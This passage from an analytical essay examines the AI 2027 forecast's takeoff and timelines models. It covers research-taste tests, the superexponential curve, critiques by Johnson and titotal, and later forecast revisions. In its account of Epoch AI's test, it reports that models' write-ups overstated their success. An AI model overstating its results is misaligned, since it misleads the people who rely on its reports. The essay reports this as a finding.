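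A smaller gain at this stage would delay the takeoff but not prevent it. If the speed-up rises smoothly from one stage to the next, as the forecast assumes, four years of human work takes about five months when the speed-up starts at 5, nearly seven months when it starts at 3, and about a year when it starts at 1.2. The reviewer also expected much smaller speed-ups at the later stages, where these doubts matter more. The AI Futures Project has since moved partway towards this view. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before full automation.

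The speed-up of 25 depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a tenfold cut in computing power would reduce research to 40% of its normal speed, and a thirtyfold cut to about 22%. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. They multiplied this by 3 because there would be many more researchers and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best, then roughly halved it because copies of one AI share blind spots.

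The 40% figure is weakly supported. It started as 60%, the median answer in a poll of six AI safety researchers, and AI 2027 lowered it because leading companies' work uses more computing power. The Inference Magazine review quotes Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, guessing that the program might go five times faster with ten times the computing power. If the same relationship holds in reverse, a tenfold cut in computing power leaves 20% of normal speed. The 7 then falls to about 3, and the 25 to about 10. Douglas's guess was casual and may include the benefit of training larger models, but it is no weaker as evidence than the poll.

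Greenblatt thought better judgement could get around much of this. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as effectively as a typical one. An AI ahead of the best employee by that gap twice over would use it 100 times as effectively as that employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a gap of 3.25 times for judgement alone, based on a survey of eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Applied twice, that gap gives about 10 times. Greenblatt's figure also covers flawless execution, so the two can't be compared directly. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all assumed that the differences among people continue far beyond the best person.

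### Tests of research judgement in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models use experiments by giving each model eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

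Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The leading models' efficiency in reaching a given result had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is the opposite of the slowdown Chau described. But the models' final scores kept doubling at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months.

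The tenfold advantage behind the forecast's superintelligent researcher is about two doublings beyond 2.3. Reaching it would take roughly six months at the recent pace or two and a half years at the older one. The extrapolation assumes that skill on small experiments carries over to large ones, which the Inference Magazine reviewer doubted. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can find a problem worth solving.

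Epoch AI's test required more invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how models tried to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. According to Owen's full report, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Owen also found that the models' write-ups overstated their success. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method.

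These results are evidence against the idea that AI could already replace a leading researcher in October 2026. They are weaker evidence about how far away that is, since the test covered a single invention. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and many human teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of problems and methods more broadly. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers in both the work they cited and the ideas they proposed. The comparison measures how well an AI anticipates human researchers, so a proposal better than any of theirs could still score badly.

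## The errors critics found in the timelines model

A takeoff in 2027 requires AI that can take over coding by then. The published argument for that is the timelines model by Lifland and Jurkovic. To have a superhuman coder by their definition, a company had to be able to run 30 AI agents for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. They calculated when such a coder would arrive in two ways, and critics found mistakes in both.

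### Extending the trend in task length

The first method extrapolates METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic started at 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. They assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month average since 2019 and a 3.5-month average since 2024, which rested on few data points. They added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, made a small correction for unreleased models, and shortened the wait to account for AI's help with research. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the numbers from a range around each estimate.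 The median was 2027 for both forecasters.

That result depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Lifland recalled on AXRP that he gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which doublings speed up, 45% to ordinary exponential growth and 10% to something slower. In the superexponential runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one. He called this setting crude and summed up his reasoning as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable".

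As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.5 months and the third 4.05. Then n doublings take 5(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 50(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the total stays below 50 months however large n becomes, and infinitely many doublings fit into a little over four years.

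| Starting horizon (illustrative) | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10 | 33 | 50 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16 | 41 | 81 |
| 15 seconds | 20,000 hours | 22 | 45 | 111 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52 | 50 | 260 |

Jurkovic's target is a month and a half of work, or 250 hours, and Lifland's is ten years, or 20,000 hours. If the doubling time stays constant, an AI that starts at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes reaches the target two and a half years later, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is four months. Shrinking the doubling time also reduces the gap between the two forecasters' dates from 31 months to about eight, even though their targets differ by a factor of 80.

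### A sloth with an abacus

Peter Johnson objected in April 2025 that the model's starting point hardly mattered, according to *AI 2027*'s survey of its critics. He said that in the model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at essentially every mental task, within a few years. When he changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

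The median in Johnson's test moved to 2035 because about half of the runs used steady or slower doubling. The test therefore shows that the superexponential runs contain almost no information about how good AI was in 2025, but it doesn't show this for the whole method. The superexponential runs still strongly influenced the headline date. If they all finish before the steady ones, they supply the first 45 percentage points of probability, and the median comes only 5 points later, among the fastest ninth of the steady runs.

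The authors replied that they had implemented the trend in "a quick-and-dirty way" that does not work for arbitrary starting points. They still considered the trend a real possibility that matched recent data, and said that neither the data nor the theory would apply to a sloth. This is partly fair, since a formula can be a good approximation over a short range and absurd outside it. But they needed a reason to think that the years from 2025 to 2028 were inside the range, and that 10% was about right. They agreed to make the curve's influence clearer, and said that their second method was much less affected and had influenced their views more.

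### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks from METR. The best human would score about 1.5, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored roughly 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They listed what an AI with that score would still lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. Forecasters from FutureSearch gave their own estimates.

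| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland, median months | FutureSearch, median months |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

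Adding the medians gives about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The model then shortened the wait to account for AI's help with research, as in the first method. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

The authors were right that this method is less sensitive to the curve. The trend in task length covers only the first gap, so the 10% compounds over fewer doublings. But the estimates for the other gaps were guesses about systems that did not exist, and competent forecasters guessed very differently. FutureSearch thought that learning to work from vague instructions would take three times as long as Lifland estimated.

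### The longer critique by titotal

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. Titotal wrote most of it before the team released a revised model on 8 June. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication.

In the critique, titotal first challenged the justification for the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the recent shortening of METR's doubling time. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. In response, titotal argued that the recent speed-up might be a one-off, and that the second point could be backwards for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Even if both reasons are sound, they don't favour this curve over others that bend upwards.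 To show this, titotal fitted two such curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

On AXRP, Lifland made a better case for faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that beats the best human at everything should succeed at almost any task, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the real curve must at some point rise faster. This is a good argument if such an AI is possible, but like Chau's S-curve, it doesn't establish when the curve would stop being exponential.

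Later measurements have not settled whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the 4.5 months the model assumed at the start. But over the first year, before counting any speedup from AI's help, a constant doubling time of that length gives 2.7 doublings and a shrinking one gives 2.9, a difference too small to detect in a year of noisy data. Lifland also said that AI had nearly saturated METR's set of tasks, so the tasks may no longer be able to measure progress by the time the two curves diverge.

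A second objection was that the model overstated how much AI had already sped up research. The model assumed that AI speeds up research in every run, so even its "exponential" runs accelerated. When titotal extended the formula back to 2022, it implied that AI had since sped up research by far more than the 3–30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. A bug that the team disclosed in December 2025 would produce this overestimate. The code should have applied growth only to the speed that AI adds, keeping the human contribution fixed, but it applied growth to the total. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the halfway speed should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the model's median about nine months earlier.

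The model also contained a conceptual mistake. Lifland told AXRP that the team had treated AI that doubles researchers' speed as doubling the rate of progress, without allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make. The takeoff forecast did allow for this. These errors mattered because the timelines forecast depended heavily on AI speeding up research. Without that speedup, titotal found, Lifland's median under the second method would have been four years later.

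The simulation did not use the S-curve fitted to RE-Bench. The forecasters set the saturation date by judgement, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal was right about the presentation but less convincing about the curve. titotal complained that the team had assumed a maximum score of about 2, when a free fit suggested that AI had nearly peaked already. Lifland answered that a ceiling near 0.5 made no sense when known solutions score 1.0.

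The most embarrassing error was a graph on the AI 2027 website that did not come from the model. It appeared beside the explanation of why a superhuman coder might arrive in early 2027. Its caption described each doubling of the time horizon as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at twice its measured horizon. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of the graph online and treated new AI models that landed near the line as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland then compared the line with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it was not typical of them. He said the mistake had not made the forecast look better, because the new models would have landed slightly above the line on a correct graph.

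### The defence of an imperfect model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500, apologized for the graph and promised to correct the write-up. They dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, about companies releasing models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that it counted against the curve. They also accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. At first they said the critique would not change their overall median much, but Lifland later amended this to say that it plausibly would.

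The AI 2027 team argued that the exercise still had value. No forecast of AGI can rest on data alone, they said, so forecasters must estimate the important factors that nobody has measured, and even a flawed model lets readers see where the numbers come from. They believed theirs was still the best available. The critique supports part of this defence, since titotal could find the errors only because the team had published its code and assumptions. But the best available model can still be a bad one, and pages of graphs and simulations can make a guess look like a measurement. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful in April.

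Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". He called it excellent and argued that the team should have submitted its work to a journal. The heading was too broad, since the errors were in one model and many people in those circles had reached their views without it. Cowen's point about review was better. The scenario went through many rounds of comments, but the team estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort. Hardly any of the outside readers looked at the model, and none raised titotal's objections. Journal referees might have raised some of them, but would probably have taken longer than the three months in which Johnson and titotal publicly critiqued the model.

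### The forecasts since

The revised model of spring 2025 moved Lifland's median dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 under the first method and from 2028 to 2030 under the second. It still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of one arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance would stay above 10% even for someone who ruled out the superexponential curve.

A flawed derivation can thus still produce a date that is not absurd. titotal drew alternative curves without endorsing any of them. The curve that followed METR's long-run trend reached Jurkovic's target in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, the dates were 2027 and 2029. The model's weakest assumption made the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder years earlier, but most of the curves without that assumption still put it within about a decade.

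The team's rebuilt model of December 2025 pushed the dates back again. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. That milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so the delay was larger than the difference in dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030.

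Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, had already argued that the timelines appendix showed at most that superhuman coding could come in 2027, not that it would. The scenario's authors claimed little more than that. Marcus also multiplied eight necessary events, each with a 5% chance, to get odds for the whole story of about four in a hundred billion. The result depends on the 5%, which he presented as generous but did not derive. At 80% each, the same multiplication gives 17%. The calculation also treats the events as independent, although AI that masters coding early is more likely to master research early too.

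When the median forecasts for AGI moved later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been given a bad forecast. Krishnan had some reason to be annoyed if he had taken AI 2027's title literally. But a later median did not rule out earlier dates, and according to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Marcus needed much stronger evidence for his claim that AGI was never going to arrive in that term than a two-year revision by forecasters whose methods he rejected.

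The revisions then began to shorten the forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the forecasts slightly again. It also conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and said it preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers.

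The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027.

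The November forecast does not support the old model, because it starts from an estimate of how much AI already helps researchers. Johnson and titotal could be right about every line of the 2025 code without affecting the new forecast. A superhuman coder in 2027 would also not show that each doubling took 10% less time. The November forecast has a different weakness, since it relies heavily on a rough estimate for a single company. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times.
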